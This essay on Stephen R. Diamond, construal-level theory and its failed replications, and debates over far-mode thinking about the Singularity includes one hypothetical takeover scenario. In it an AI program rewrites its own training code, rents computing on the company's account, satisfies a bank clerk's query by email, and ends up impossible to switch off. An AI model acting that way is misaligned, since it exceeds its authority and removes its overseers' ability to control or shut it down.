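# Stephen R. Diamond on near and far thinking and belief in the Singularity

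## Construal-level theory and Hanson's use of it on forecasts about AI

Stephen R. Diamond writes legal briefs and holds a doctorate in psychology. On his blog, Juridical Coherence, he writes about subjects as varied as cognitive dissonance and the freedom of the police to lie. Some of his essays there draw on construal-level theory, which is a social psychology theory about abstract and concrete thinking. He also commented on economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, where he attacked the Singularity Institute and its supporters.

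The Singularity is a predicted point at which machines exceed human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast. The Singularity Institute, an organisation centred on the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked on the risk from such machines and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Many of its supporters came from the rationalists, the community that grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong.

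Construal-level theory bears on belief in the Singularity because the Singularity is remote, global and hypothetical. If people think about such things in a predictably faulty way, that fault may contribute to the belief, whatever the evidence. Hanson voiced this suspicion about distant futures in general in 2008. Diamond adopted Hanson's terms "near-mode" and "far-mode" for concrete and abstract thinking, crediting him in a usage note to Diamond (2017), *27.2. Epistemological implications of a reduction of theoretical implausibility to cognitive dissonance*.

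### How the theory works

Liberman and Trope (2008), in *The psychology of transcending the here and now*, start from the premise that people directly experience only themselves, here and now. People have to construct everything else in their minds, such as next year, a foreign city, a stranger's feelings or a choice they didn't make, and the theory calls this "construal." *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010) distinguishes four kinds of distance from the self: time, space, social distance and hypotheticality. Other people are more distant the less they resemble oneself, and unlikely events are more distant than likely ones.

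The theory's main claim is that distance of any of these kinds makes people think more abstractly. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, give the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the couple's love for each other. The day before, the same guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. A commentary in defence of the theory, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* (2026), argues that this happens because higher-level constructs change less over distance. A guest can be confident a year in advance that there will be vows, but not about how they will get to the ceremony.

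The effect is also supposed to work in reverse, so that thinking abstractly about something makes it seem more distant. In *The effect of level of construal on the temporal distance of activity*, Liberman, Trope and colleagues (2007) ran four studies comparing people who thought about why one would do something with people who thought about how. Thinking about "why" made a more distant time seem right for doing it. Together, the two effects form a loop in which people think more abstractly about a remote subject, and thinking abstractly makes it feel even more remote. Trope and Liberman add that the four distances affect one another, so that an event far off in time also tends to seem less likely and to concern other people.

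### What the experiments found

In a founding 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to choose between two descriptions of each of 19 everyday activities. For "locking a door" the choices were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". Some participants imagined doing these things tomorrow, others next year. The next-year group chose the abstract description more often, with an effect size of d = 0.92. Here d is the gap between two group averages in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. In 2006, Kentaro Fujita and colleagues, including Trope and Liberman, found a smaller effect for distance in space (d = 0.55) when they had 68 New York students imagine a new apartment either about 3 miles away or outside Los Angeles, about 3,000 miles away. Calderon and colleagues (2025), who obtained the materials from the original researchers,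 describe both designs in the accepted manuscript of their replication report.

Hundreds of experiments followed, and a 2015 meta-analysis found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstraction. Most of those experiments were small, with a median sample of 70, so Calderon and colleagues organized a much larger test in which 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions collected usable answers from 11,775 people. The journal reviewed the plan before anyone gathered data. The laboratories closely repeated the 1998 and 2006 experiments. For social distance and likelihood, the team found no suitable original experiments, so it adapted the same designs.

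| Distance | Near and far versions | Participants | Original d | Replication d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | tomorrow / next year | 2,941 | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | outside one's own city / outside a distant one | 2,973 | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | a similar / a dissimilar person | 2,926 | none | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | a 95% / a 5% chance | 2,936 | none | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

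Only the result for time was in the direction the theory predicts, and the effect was tiny. People imagining next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for people imagining tomorrow. The top of the new interval (0.16) is below the bottom of the 1998 one (0.18). When the team excluded participants who had failed a comprehension question, the new interval included zero.

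The wording of the descriptions explains why the social result appears to refute the theory. The abstract descriptions mostly sound nicer, and participants picked nicer descriptions for people who resembled themselves. When Calderon and colleagues corrected for this, the effect disappeared (d = 0.006). The same correction slightly raised the effect of time, to 0.12, which favors the theory.

Defenders of the theory reject the replication. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* lists several problems with it: inattentive participants, people answering in a language not their own, translations that lost the point of the materials, and confusing or weak manipulations of distance. It also reports a reanalysis and a new study, both of which show an effect of time. Some of these criticisms have merit. About 17% of participants failed the comprehension question, and participants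 rated the distance used in an experiment they had not taken part in, rather than the one used in their own. But the replication found no sign that country or language made a difference, which weakens the case that bad translation explains the result. The defenders' new results also concern only time, for which the replication had already found a trace of an effect.

A separate audit agrees with the replication. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at the SIPS conference on improving psychological science, reports that 19 of 20 randomly selected published studies of the theory failed to replicate, with samples two and a half times the size of the originals.

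Findings also conflict on how abstract thinking affects moral judgment. Tal Eyal, Liberman and Trope argued in 2008 that distance makes moral judgments more extreme. Moral principles are abstract and excuses are concrete, so people judging a case of incest from a distance give less weight to the fact that the siblings were adults and used contraception. Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, tried to build on this and found the reverse. They had 34 students write down either why or how one would maintain one's health, a standard way of inducing abstract or concrete thought respectively, and then judge four offences, including incest. The "how" group was harsher, at 3.67 against 2.55 on a scale where 5 is the harshest judgment. In a further experiment, concrete thinkers also rated good deeds as more virtuous.

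Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, then repeated experiments from both sides in Belgrade. Distance in time had no effect. Judging from a third person's viewpoint made people harsher, as Eyal's team had found, while the why-and-how exercise reproduced Gong and Medin's result. These last two results conflict, though they should agree if distance works by making thought abstract.

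The theory therefore has weak support, and it does not justify inferring that people must be thinking abstractly about a subject because the subject is far away. The best evidence suggests that distance has little or no effect on how abstractly people think. A defender might expect a larger effect at distances greater than a year, since none of these experiments asked people to imagine the next century. But the effect was no larger in the laboratories where the manipulation of distance felt strongest.

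The distinction between abstract and concrete thinking has better support than the law about distance. Telling people outright to think in one way or the other shifts their answers on the door-locking questionnaire a great deal (d = 1.42). So it still makes sense to call somebody's thinking about the Singularity abstract, but the evidence has to come from what the person says and writes, because the date of the event doesn't show how abstractly they think about it.

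### Hanson's near and far modes

Hanson made the theory looser and more ambitious. In his version, people think in a near mode, a far mode or a mixture of the two, and each mode is a set of habits. In *Near-Far Summary*, written just after Trope and Liberman's 2010 review came out, Hanson says that each near aspect tends to bring the other near aspects to mind, and that far aspects do the same for each other. Elsewhere on the blog, he wrote that people in far mode assume there are fewer relevant categories and that each is more uniform.

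Hanson says far mode makes people more idealistic, and he grants that civilization depends on it for perspective and self-control. But *Near-Far Summary* also calls far minds "more deluded and hypocritical", and it ends by jokingly naming civilized man *homo hypocritus*. The joke reflects his idea that far mode evolved to manage the impression a person makes on others. Professing ideals about remote matters makes people look good, and it is easy because those ideals seldom dictate what they do day to day. Near mode, meanwhile, serves their own interests.

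The summary contains no argument for its claim about hypocrisy, and no experiment about locking doors could show where abstract thought came from. Diamond objects to a view of this kind in a 2017 essay, though he attributes it only to "at least one commentator". He has a rival account of what far mode is for.

Hanson suggested that near choices generally strike a decent balance between practical constraints and basic values. Several commenters doubted this, citing people who hit the snooze button, eat unhealthy food and drive home drunk. One pointed out that people sign up for payroll savings and hand over their car keys when the temptation is still distant. Anyone who criticizes a belief as "far-mode" has to answer this objection, because a belief formed in near mode may be no better.

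### The post of November 2008

Hanson first applied the theory to the future on 26 November 2008, five days after Liberman and Trope's article appeared in *Science*. He was then in the middle of a long exchange with Yudkowsky over whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event that both men called "foom". The post, "Abstract/Distant Future Bias", is a chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which collects the exchange. It opens with two lists, which come to roughly this:

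| Near | Far |
|---|---|
| here, now, me, us | there, then, them |
| likely, real, local events that break with the trend | unlikely, hypothetical, global events that follow it |
| detail, context, incidental features | schemas, core features tied to a goal |
| safe and feasible acts | risky and desirable acts |
| minor local concerns | central symbolic concerns |
| people close by, with changeable traits | distant people with fixed traits |

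The far list also includes confident predictions and polarized evaluations. Gong and Medin's results are evidence against including polarized evaluations, at least for moral judgments. To support including confident predictions, Hanson could cite the *Science* article's finding that students were more confident an experiment would confirm a theory when they expected it to take place further in the future. The same article reported that people accepted longer odds for bigger prizes when choosing among later bets, and that they gave less weight to a guest lecture's convenience, relative to how interesting it was, when the lecture was more distant.

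Hanson argues that the items in each column call one another to mind, but mostly do not occur together in reality. A distant event can be likely, messy and full of people much like ourselves. So anybody who thinks about the distant future will imagine it with features from the far list that the evidence doesn't support. Such a person will be overconfident, rely too much on trends and theories, neglect detail, and expect the main events to happen somewhere remote, such as space. They will also see other people as a single organized and untrustworthy bloc, overlook feasibility, and be attracted to gambles for the sake of grand values. Hanson implies that readers will recognize this pattern.

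He then describes a scenario that he thinks people readily believe, in which history moves toward a conflict predicted by theory, with a united and alien enemy and risky plans to defeat it. He contrasts this with a scenario they tend to neglect, in which trillions of quirky creatures live peacefully in many uncoordinated cultures, occupied with everyday pleasures.

Strictly, Hanson's post implies very little about AI forecasts, since it never mentions AI and draws conclusions only about distant futures in general. Readers in the middle of that debate could easily apply it to AI, because a hostile superintelligence is a good example of an alien enemy, and a project to build a safe one first is a good example of a risky plan. But Hanson gives no probability or date. He adds that a bias toward seeing things a certain way "doesn't mean they aren't that way", and asks only that it give people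 pause. The post is therefore a reason to hold such forecasts with less confidence and to think more about duller futures, but not a reason to think the forecasts are false.

Hanson's case against a sudden takeover by one AI rested on other arguments. Eleven days earlier he had discussed Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and whose team publicly demonstrated the mouse in 1968. Engelbart had the kind of head start that ought to matter, but his team displaced almost nobody. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky replied to that argument on its merits, disputing how much a computer mouse helps anyone invent the next one.

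Yudkowsky replied to the post on bias with a point of logic, asking whether Hanson was trying to "reverse stupidity". Suppose a bias inclines people toward a future with nine features, A1 to A9. Correcting for it means giving more weight to futures that lack at least one of the nine, not expecting a future that lacks them all, and Hanson's peaceful trillions looked a good deal like the latter. If each feature were independent and had a 50% chance, a future with all nine would have a chance of 1 in 512, and so would a future with none. The chance of a mixture would be 510 in 512. In a second comment, Yudkowsky rewrote Hanson's sentence to refer to futures with "at least one" of the neglected elements, and conceded that the result was less poetic.

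Hanson answered that the bias seems to persist after its first use. He thought people have an inborn tendency to keep adding compatible elements to a scenario, no matter how many it already has. He admitted that the researchers had reported no data directly on this point.

Yudkowsky's logic is stronger here, but Hanson's answer does show how a modest bias could cause a large error. If the bias raises the apparent chance of each of nine independent features from 50% to 60%, the whole scenario looks about five times as likely as it is. Whether this happens is a question for experiment, and the later results count against Hanson. The post's argument requires one far feature to evoke the others reliably, but in the large replication, distance in time, the most successful of the four distances, barely evoked abstraction.

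The contrast between the modes is easiest to see when the same forecast is worded in each. In far mode, the forecast is that within thirty years machine intelligence will surpass mankind, improve itself beyond human understanding and take control of the future.

A near-mode version of the forecast begins on a Monday twenty-eight years from now, at a company of four hundred people. A program there does most of the engineers' work, and it proposes a change to the code that trains it. Two engineers, one just back from leave, read the change for an hour and approve it. The new version is better at finding the next change, and by Thursday nobody in the building can follow what it writes. It rents more computers on the company's account. A clerk at the bank queries the payment, gets a sensible email in reply and lets it through. Some months later the program runs so many of the systems people depend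 on that no one can switch it off.

Both versions predict the same outcome within the same thirty years. The far version reads smoothly, like a theory, and offers little to dispute except its premises. The near version raises specific doubts about whether an hour's review is realistic, whether faster code helps when the bottleneck is chips, and why the bank stops at one email. These are questions of feasibility, which Hanson says far mode neglects. But a reader who finds the near version more probable has also made a mistake, because the clerk, the email and the engineer back from leave are extra details that would all have to come true.

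## What Diamond said about the Singularity at Overcoming Bias, and the replies

Diamond's known remarks about the Singularity come from an argument in the comments under Hanson's post "Biases of Fiction". They are only a few sentences long and don't mention near or far mode. Commenting at Overcoming Bias as srdiamond, he wrote that almost all of Yudkowsky's "fan club" were engineers. He conceded that most philosophers and historians were "full of crap", but said they knew enough to stay away from "that kind of con" and wouldn't be seen giving $20,000 to a Singularity fund drive, as engineers did. One of his comments links to an essay he published on 12 October 2012, so the exchange is no older than that.

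Most of the argument was about psychology and the philosophy of science. Diamond's opponent, a commenter called dmytryl, disliked the Institute as much as Diamond did but dismissed his psychological arguments. Dmytryl's objections apply to any attempt to explain a belief by the mode of thinking in which people hold it.

### The dispute over the two systems

Diamond's one remark about far mode in the thread is favourable. It concerns loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Diamond thought that people who consciously try to correct for it go too far the other way, and that far mode and literature correct for it more efficiently.

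He gives his reasons in the essay he linked to, Juridical Coherence's *14.4. The deeper solution to the mystery of moralism* (2012). The essay adopts the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast, automatic and unconscious, and System 2, which is slow and conscious. In Diamond's account, System 2 can make a decision itself, set criteria and leave the decision to System 1, or interrupt System 1 when something looks wrong. Far mode means leaving the decision to System 1. His example is a voter who feels a duty to vote but also a duty not to "lower the bar" by choosing between two bad candidates. Diamond thinks only trained intuition can weigh these duties against each other, and that a voter who suspects himself of laziness and consciously corrects for it will end up voting when he doesn't really want to.

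Diamond's far mode depends on the two systems, which dmytryl called a fiction. He took Kahneman's example of slow thinking, multiplying 17 by 24. He multiplied 24 by 20 to get 480, then subtracted 24 times 3, which he knew was 72. He said each step was a knee-jerk reaction, and so was the plan. Everyone knows that several steps can solve problems that one step can't, and he saw no need for a second system to explain it.

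This argument works well against the idea that the mind has two separate systems. But Diamond had already called them "fictional systems" in his essay, and he defined System 2 by its use of working memory. Someone doing dmytryl's sum has to hold 480 in mind while finding 72, which makes it different from recognizing a face, even if each step is automatic.

dmytryl also called the distinction Freud's id and ego under a new name, made attractive to transhumanists (people who hope to overcome human limits through technology). Diamond replied that he had no truck with transhumanists and that dmytryl had the wrong part of Freud. The ego includes conscious, preconscious and unconscious processes, so the line between ego and id is not the line between conscious and automatic thought. Diamond is right about Freud, though this does nothing to show that the distinction is useful.

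To test usefulness, dmytryl asked for a trial of whether people who have learned about the two systems are better at predicting what others will do than people who haven't. Diamond pointed him to half a century of experiments on controlled and automatic processes. Those experiments exist, but they don't test what dmytryl asked about, and Diamond named no study that does.

Instead, he questioned the demand for predictions. The philosopher W. V. Quine had shown, he said, that no theory has unequivocal implications, and even physics has only plausibility arguments. dmytryl answered with a rule of probability: if an event could not lower your confidence in a theory even slightly, its failure to happen should not raise your confidence. The rule follows from the fact that your present confidence must equal the average of your possible later confidences, weighted by how likely each is:

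P(T) = P(E) × P(T given E) + P(not E) × P(T given not E)

Suppose you give the two-systems theory a 50% chance of being true and think dmytryl's trial is as likely to succeed as to fail. If success would raise your confidence to 70%, failure has to lower it to 30%. Diamond replied that evidence can reduce confidence in a theory even when the theory makes no unequivocal prediction. That is true, but dmytryl's rule allows for it. If success would raise confidence in such a theory, failure still has to lower it. Dmytryl had also said that he didn't expect one experiment to overturn a theory.

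Any far-mode explanation of belief in the Singularity has to distinguish people who only praise the Institute from people who give it money. Someone who only praises it fits Hanson's picture of far-mode ideals that require little sacrifice, but an engineer who gives it $20,000 doesn't. If a critic calls both of them far-mode, the label has no predictive value. Diamond himself told dmytryl that the important thing was to distinguish belief, on which people act, from opinion, and by that standard the donor looks like a believer. The donations that Diamond held against the engineers are therefore evidence against explaining their belief as far-mode.

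### Engineers and philosophers

Diamond offered no figures for his claim about engineers. dmytryl offered a more mundane explanation, that engineers far outnumber philosophers and sometimes have a lot of money. Suppose 100,000 engineers and 1,000 philosophers each have $20,000 to spare, and one in a thousand of each group gives it to the Institute. The Institute then has 100 engineers and one philosopher among its donors, even though the two groups are equally likely to give. To show that engineers are especially prone to the belief, Diamond would have needed the rate of belief in each profession.

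dmytryl also offered a counterexample. Katja Grace, whom he took Diamond to be citing as a philosophical authority, had "bought into this scam" to the point of moving to another continent, he said. In fact Diamond had mentioned Grace only to disagree with her about loss aversion. A better counterexample was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who was already writing about the dangers of superintelligent machines.

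Diamond and dmytryl also disagreed about what was wrong with Yudkowsky. dmytryl thought Yudkowsky's disdain for philosophy was hypocritical, since he did so much of it. Diamond thought the disdain was sincere. He said Yudkowsky had no idea what philosophy was about and tried to settle conceptual questions by "purely empirical theorizing". He added that dmytryl did the same, only with better science. dmytryl asked what was empirical about it, and he is more convincing here, since Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson about the nine features of a future, for instance, was pure logic.

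None of this addresses whether a machine could improve itself quickly, or whether the Institute could do anything about it. Other critics did discuss such questions. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky set out his objections as co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute, read a draft and largely agreed. He replied that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the Institute's past competence, or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. He placed Karnofsky's argument about "tool" AI in the second group. Such software gives people answers and leaves the acting to them. Criticism of the Institute's arguments and record led its director to admit faults, which Diamond's remarks about its donors were unlikely to do.

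### Whether Diamond made the far-mode charge

There is no known passage in which Diamond describes belief in the Singularity or in urgent risk from AI as far-mode. His essays from May 2013 to July 2017 don't discuss either subject. He may have done so in some other comment, but attributing the charge to him would require citing the passage.

Diamond applied construal-level theory to many other subjects. In Disputed Issues (2012), his blog on legal writing, he used it to explain why short sentences are emphatic. He thought that people read in far mode and take in a sentence as a unit. In Juridical Coherence's *17.1. Societal implications of ego-depletion theory and construal-level theory* (2012), he applied it to elections. He argued that far mode should dominate when governments formulate policy, and near mode when local officials carry it out. He proposed that local bodies elect the higher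 levels of government, so that each higher level would be more far-mode.

Diamond did not consider "far-mode" an insult. He thought abstract thinking had evolved for foresight, as he explained in Juridical Coherence's *24.0. Abstract construal is offline thinking* (2014), and that it could pick out the causes that matter for long-term prediction. But he also thought people generally have to test their abstract intuitions against concrete facts. A critic who wants to use Diamond's ideas against the Singularity should start from that requirement and argue that believers had not done the testing, which a reader could check by looking at what they wrote.

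### The charge on LessWrong

Others did make the far-mode charge directly to the rationalists, who knew the vocabulary well. *Near/Far Thinking*, LessWrong's reference entry on the subject by Babcock, Nesov and Grognor, repeats Hanson's two lists.

One exchange, from about 2011, followed a post by Muehlhauser on how thoroughly people connect their beliefs. A paragraph by the statistician I. J. Good, on machines that design better machines, had changed Muehlhauser's life. He quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley to work for the Institute. He wrote that most people don't follow a new belief that far, and he thought they should learn to.

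In *All of rwallace's Comments + Replies*, the programmer rwallace thought this was a disaster. He argued that everyone picks up false far-mode beliefs, and that people survive because they don't act on them. A man who believes he will go to heaven may still take penicillin when he gets pneumonia. Rwallace thought Muehlhauser had lost that protection. Like Diamond, he thought technical people were especially at risk. Diamond gave no reason for this, but rwallace argued that they trust long chains of logic elsewhere because such chains work in their jobs.

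The commenter drethelin replied that the same separation lets ridiculous beliefs exist. If people based their religion on the kind of evidence they use to judge whether their car is running, nobody could talk them into it, just as no mechanic could persuade them that a car "works" when it won't start. This is a good reply, and it reverses the charge. On drethelin's view, the person to worry about is the one who professes belief in the Singularity but lives as if it were false, since nothing forces that person to check the belief.

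Another commenter, Giles, asked what being more sceptical of far beliefs would involve, and in which direction he was likely to be wrong if he already held a spread of probabilities over possible futures. rwallace told him to move away from futures that resemble stories, particularly those in which he and his friends are the superheroes, and toward futures in which the main dangers are dreary. Someone else suggested that people put too much weight on their favourite theory.

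Nornagest objected that people can fit almost any sequence of events into a story. He granted that detailed forecasts, such as Ray Kurzweil's timeline for the Singularity and Hanson's picture of a future economy, are less likely than they feel. But he didn't think this counted against the general idea that machines might overtake people, which specifies very few details. Yudkowsky had made much the same point to Hanson in 2008. This point answers one objection to the general idea but doesn't establish how probable the idea was to begin with.

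The most useful exchange in the thread was about evidence rather than near and far modes. rwallace asked what would count as evidence against a Singularity, and a commenter's list included the possibility that the human brain is already close to the physical limits of computation. rwallace thought it was fairly close. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁸ operations a second on 20 watts, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, and put the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit at 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The first figure is 5,000 times the second. Even if each operation handles five bits, his numbers leave room for a machine a thousand times as efficient as the brain, less any losses to practical difficulties such as error correction, so belief in a Singularity comfortably passes this test.

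### Vassar's defence of far mode

Michael Vassar, then president of the Institute, accepted the diagnosis and treated it as partly a compliment. His post, *A speculation on Near and Far Modes*, is about cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that later medicine can revive them. The commenter Steven Kaas had noticed that cryonics seemed far-mode in suspiciously many ways. Vassar guessed that its advocates were the ones thinking in far mode.

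In Vassar's account, most adults live in near mode. They occasionally use far mode to signal, but ignore the conclusions they reach in it. Children have to rely on far mode because they lack the practical knowledge that near mode requires, and some people never grow out of this. Vassar linked their condition to Asperger's syndrome and other disorders, but he also said that such people need artificial ways of reasoning and credited them with developing mathematics, science and capitalism. He expected a declining civilization to reach a point where only people in extreme far mode could recognize some plainly correct idea, and he thought cryonics was that idea.

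LessWrong's readers criticized this. One compared near-mode and far-mode people to the other pairs of types that "people invent to feel better about themselves". Another complained, as dmytryl did about the two systems, that claims about the modes never seemed to produce precise predictions. A third thought that cryonics might be unpopular only because it had become associated with unfashionable people. If a plainly correct idea looks as absurd to everyone in near mode as a plainly absurd one does, we also can't use Vassar's theory to distinguish visionaries from cranks.

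One commenter raised a problem for both Vassar and his critics, writing that mathematical and analytic reasoning is near mode and that far mode works more by analogy. Diamond later took a similar view in *27.2. Epistemological implications of a reduction of theoretical implausibility to cognitive dissonance*, where he calls the practice of mathematics near-mode despite its abstract content. If that is right, somebody who works through an argument about self-improving machines line by line is thinking in near mode, even if the machines are far off. The charge of far-mode thinking would then apply more to a supporter who likes the sound of the conclusion than to the theorist who derived it.

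### What the mode of a belief can show

Suppose that a critic could establish that believers in the Singularity think about it in far mode. The belief might still be true. Learning that people hold a belief abstractly changes its odds by the ratio

P(held abstractly, given true) / P(held abstractly, given false)

In 2012 the Singularity was distant, global and hypothetical whether or not it would ever happen. If those features make people think abstractly, they would have done so in either case. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the fact that people think abstractly about the Singularity barely changes the odds that it will happen.

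A defender of the charge could instead make the narrower claim that it weakens believers' testimony as evidence. An outsider with no time to study the arguments might give the Singularity a 20% chance, then meet a clever person who is convinced of it. If such people would be convinced 90% of the time when a Singularity is coming and 30% of the time when it isn't, the outsider should raise that estimate to about 43%. But if far-mode habits would convince them 80% of the time even when it isn't coming, the outsider should raise it only to about 22%.

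The narrower claim is sound, and it would justify ignoring how many people give to the Institute or how fervently they talk, but not ignoring their arguments. It also applies to the sceptics, who were thinking about the same remote event with the same kind of mind. To favour one side, the critic has to show that far mode pushes people toward belief rather than disbelief. Hanson's list of far features includes dramatic global events, which suggests that it does. But the experiments give little support to the idea that distance makes people think abstractly, let alone that it draws them to dramatic ideas.

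### Now that AI is closer

The charge seemed more natural when superintelligent machines were further off. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote *The Singularity Is Far* after reading Kurzweil, who expected the Singularity by about 2045. Aaronson thought that superintelligent AI was possible "a century hence" but less likely than people supposed, and that it was no excuse for neglecting war, poverty and disease. He expected his fellow nerds to find this view bizarre.

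Much of that distance has gone. AI programs write software and carry out long pieces of work, and researchers can watch how they misbehave. By the theory, a person who studies such programs all day has little reason to think about them in far mode. But time is only one of the four distances, and an AI takeover is still hypothetical. A critic can still say that people slide from concrete facts about current programs to an abstract story about future ones. It is fair to check a particular argument for this, though that takes more work than noting how far off the predicted events are.

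Later developments in AI have also counted against some of the people who made the charge. In the exchange about Muehlhauser, rwallace maintained that building a machine with even a noteworthy fraction of human intelligence was far beyond any human mind. In a later comment he ruled out several ways of making AI, including a brute-force search with a great deal of computing power, because they don't work for other software. Modern AI was made in a way close to that, by using vast amounts of computing power to adjust programs that nobody fully understands. His rule was a near-mode one, drawn from concrete experience with compilers, search engines and accounts systems, but it still misled him about AI.

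## Diamond's four types of ideology, and where engineers fit

Diamond never explained why engineers in particular would fall for the Institute, but his blog contains the beginnings of an explanation. In essays written between March 2012 and July 2013, he classified political ideologies by near and far mode, and the last essay ends with a paragraph on engineers.

### The classification

In Juridical Coherence's *15.0. A taxonomy of political ideologies based on construal-level theory* (2012), Diamond accepts the left-right spectrum as a good guide to what ideologies stand for, but wanted to sort them by how their followers think. An ideology can treat its issue abstractly, as a long-term matter, or concretely, as an immediate problem. It can also propose abstract means, such as a whole new kind of society, or concrete ones, such as a particular law. Combining these two choices gives four types.

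| | Concrete means | Abstract means |
|---|---|---|
| **Concrete issue** | Managerialism: the Obama administration saw a shortfall in private health insurance and required people to have it | Demagogism: the Nazis objected to the wealth and alleged influence of Jewish bankers and proposed a world under Aryan rule |
| **Abstract issue** | Monomaniacalism: libertarians want liberty and propose to cut taxes and spending | Utopianism: communists want to end oppression and exploitation and propose a communist system |

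Diamond thought managerialism gets things done but has no long-term vision. He placed utopianism mostly on the left, though he allowed for a religious version on the right, which hopes to defeat sin by converting everyone. He considered this version rare because the right represents property owners, whom commerce trains to think about the near term. Populists often dislike commerce, and he thought they adopt abstract means in reaction to it. He grouped the libertarians with Stalinism, which reduced the abstract aim of socialism to nationalizing industry in a single country.

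Diamond considered the two mismatched types, Demagogism and Monomaniacalism, the more irrational. He theorized that the features of each mode call one another to mind, and inferred that an ideology's issue and means will tend to be at the same level. When they aren't, its followers have to think in both modes at once, and the modes interfere with each other. In his view, all ideologies fail to connect vision with expediency, but the mismatched ones make the problem worse by combining the two clumsily.

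Diamond's account of the Monomaniacal type is hard to reconcile with construal-level theory, which he drew on. The theory treats the reason for an action as more abstract than the way of doing it, so aims and means are normally at different levels of abstraction. A man who locks his door with a key to secure his house has an abstract aim and a concrete means, and so does a health ministry that hands out bed nets to rid a country of malaria. Neither seems irrational, yet both have the structure that Diamond calls Monomaniacal.

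In December 2012, Diamond himself recommended a mismatch to governments, proposing that far-mode bodies make policy and near-mode bodies apply it. He could answer that nobody would have to think in both modes at once because different people would do each job, but a political movement can divide its work the same way.

Diamond's example of Stalinism suggests a better account of what goes wrong. Many sensible people pursue an abstract aim through concrete measures. The Stalinists' mistake, as he describes it, was to equate the two, so that they could count socialism as achieved once the state owned the factories, whatever had happened to the workers. A critic can look for this mistake in any movement by asking whether its measures lead to its aim.

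### Which part of an ideology matters most

Two months later, in Juridical Coherence's *15.1 Utopianism, Demagogism, and Managerialism are left, right, and center* (2012), Diamond argued that ideologists care most about whichever part of their ideology, issue or means, they think about abstractly. He reasoned that people consult their goals and values in far mode and judge importance by them. Utopians should therefore be firm about both issue and means, and Managerialists about neither. Demagogists should be firm about means and careless about issues, and Monomaniacalists the reverse.

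Diamond's example of Demagogism was the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. It accused Obama of endangering medical benefits for the elderly and also of refusing to cut the budget. Diamond took the inconsistency as a sign that the issues hardly mattered to the movement, and that its real commitment was to privatizing what government does. His example of a Monomaniacalist was Ron Paul, a libertarian congressman. Critics had accused Paul of opportunism in choosing allies, and Diamond thought the allies were "mere vehicles" for Paul's commitment to liberty. Paul's refusal to vote for any spending bill looks like firmness about means, which the theory doesn't predict. Diamond explained that refusing is concrete whereas affirming is abstract, so a Monomaniacalist may well be rigid about what he rejects.

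By July 2013 Diamond had noticed a conflict in his use of construal-level theory. According to the theory, as he now read it, near and concrete things seem more important to people, but he had used it to argue that ideologists put the abstract part first. His solution, in Juridical Coherence's *15.3. Why ideology types and the political spectrum match* (2013), was to distinguish what is most important in the ideology from what is most important to the people who hold it. In what he called the theory of ideological concealment, the part they prize in public conceals the part they care about more.

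Each type of ideologue hides something different. Managerialists serve powerful interests, so they have to look flexible and hide how firmly they are committed to the status quo. Utopians speak for people who are weak individually but can resist together, so they have to look implacable and hide their willingness to compromise. Demagogists hide a narrow self-interest that would break up their coalitions if their allies understood it. Monomaniacalists hide their rigidity and obsessiveness, which would lose them serious support.

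The Utopian case is the most persuasive. The Social Democratic parties of the Second International, a federation of socialist parties founded in 1889, had a Maximum Program, which was socialism, and a Minimum Program of concrete reforms. Diamond says they emphasized socialism while pursuing the reforms, because the threat of socialism helped them bargain. The motive makes sense, and a historian could check the claim by comparing what the parties said with what they settled for.

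The other examples are weaker because Diamond had already used them to support the opposite conclusion. In 2012 he took the Tea Party's concern for medical benefits as a sign that it didn't much mind which issues it raised, but in 2013 he took the same concern as a sign of what its elderly members wanted above all. He treated Paul's means as ways to achieve liberty in the first essay, then argued in the second that Paul's talk of liberty concealed that his priorities were the gold standard and voting against tax bills. If an ideologist who acts on his professed ideals confirms the 2012 theory, and one who acts against them confirms the 2013 theory, then a defender who switches between the theories can explain either kind of conduct, so by dmytryl's rule of probability neither counts as evidence.

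Diamond has a partial defence, because he ties three of the types to social classes with definite interests. If he is right about the Utopians, a workers' party should sound less willing to compromise as a negotiation approaches, and this prediction could turn out to be false. But he says Monomaniacalism corresponds only to "amorphous class interests", so his theory predicts least about the type he assigned engineers to.

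### Engineers, rich and otherwise

According to the 2013 essay, an ideology draws support from the interests of a social class and the habits of thought of an occupation. Diamond then says that engineers "are prone to Monomaniacalist thinking", but gives no reason or evidence. One guess is that engineers are trained to find concrete steps toward goals that employers and clients usually set, so they might accept a grand aim without much scrutiny and get straight to work. This wouldn't distinguish them from surgeons, builders and army officers, who also work toward goals that others have set.

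Diamond adds that the two sources, interests and habits of thought, can conflict. An engineer who becomes very wealthy has an interest in the status quo, which Managerialism expresses better. His interests and habits of thought then don't support each other, so Diamond calls him "an unlikely ideologist".

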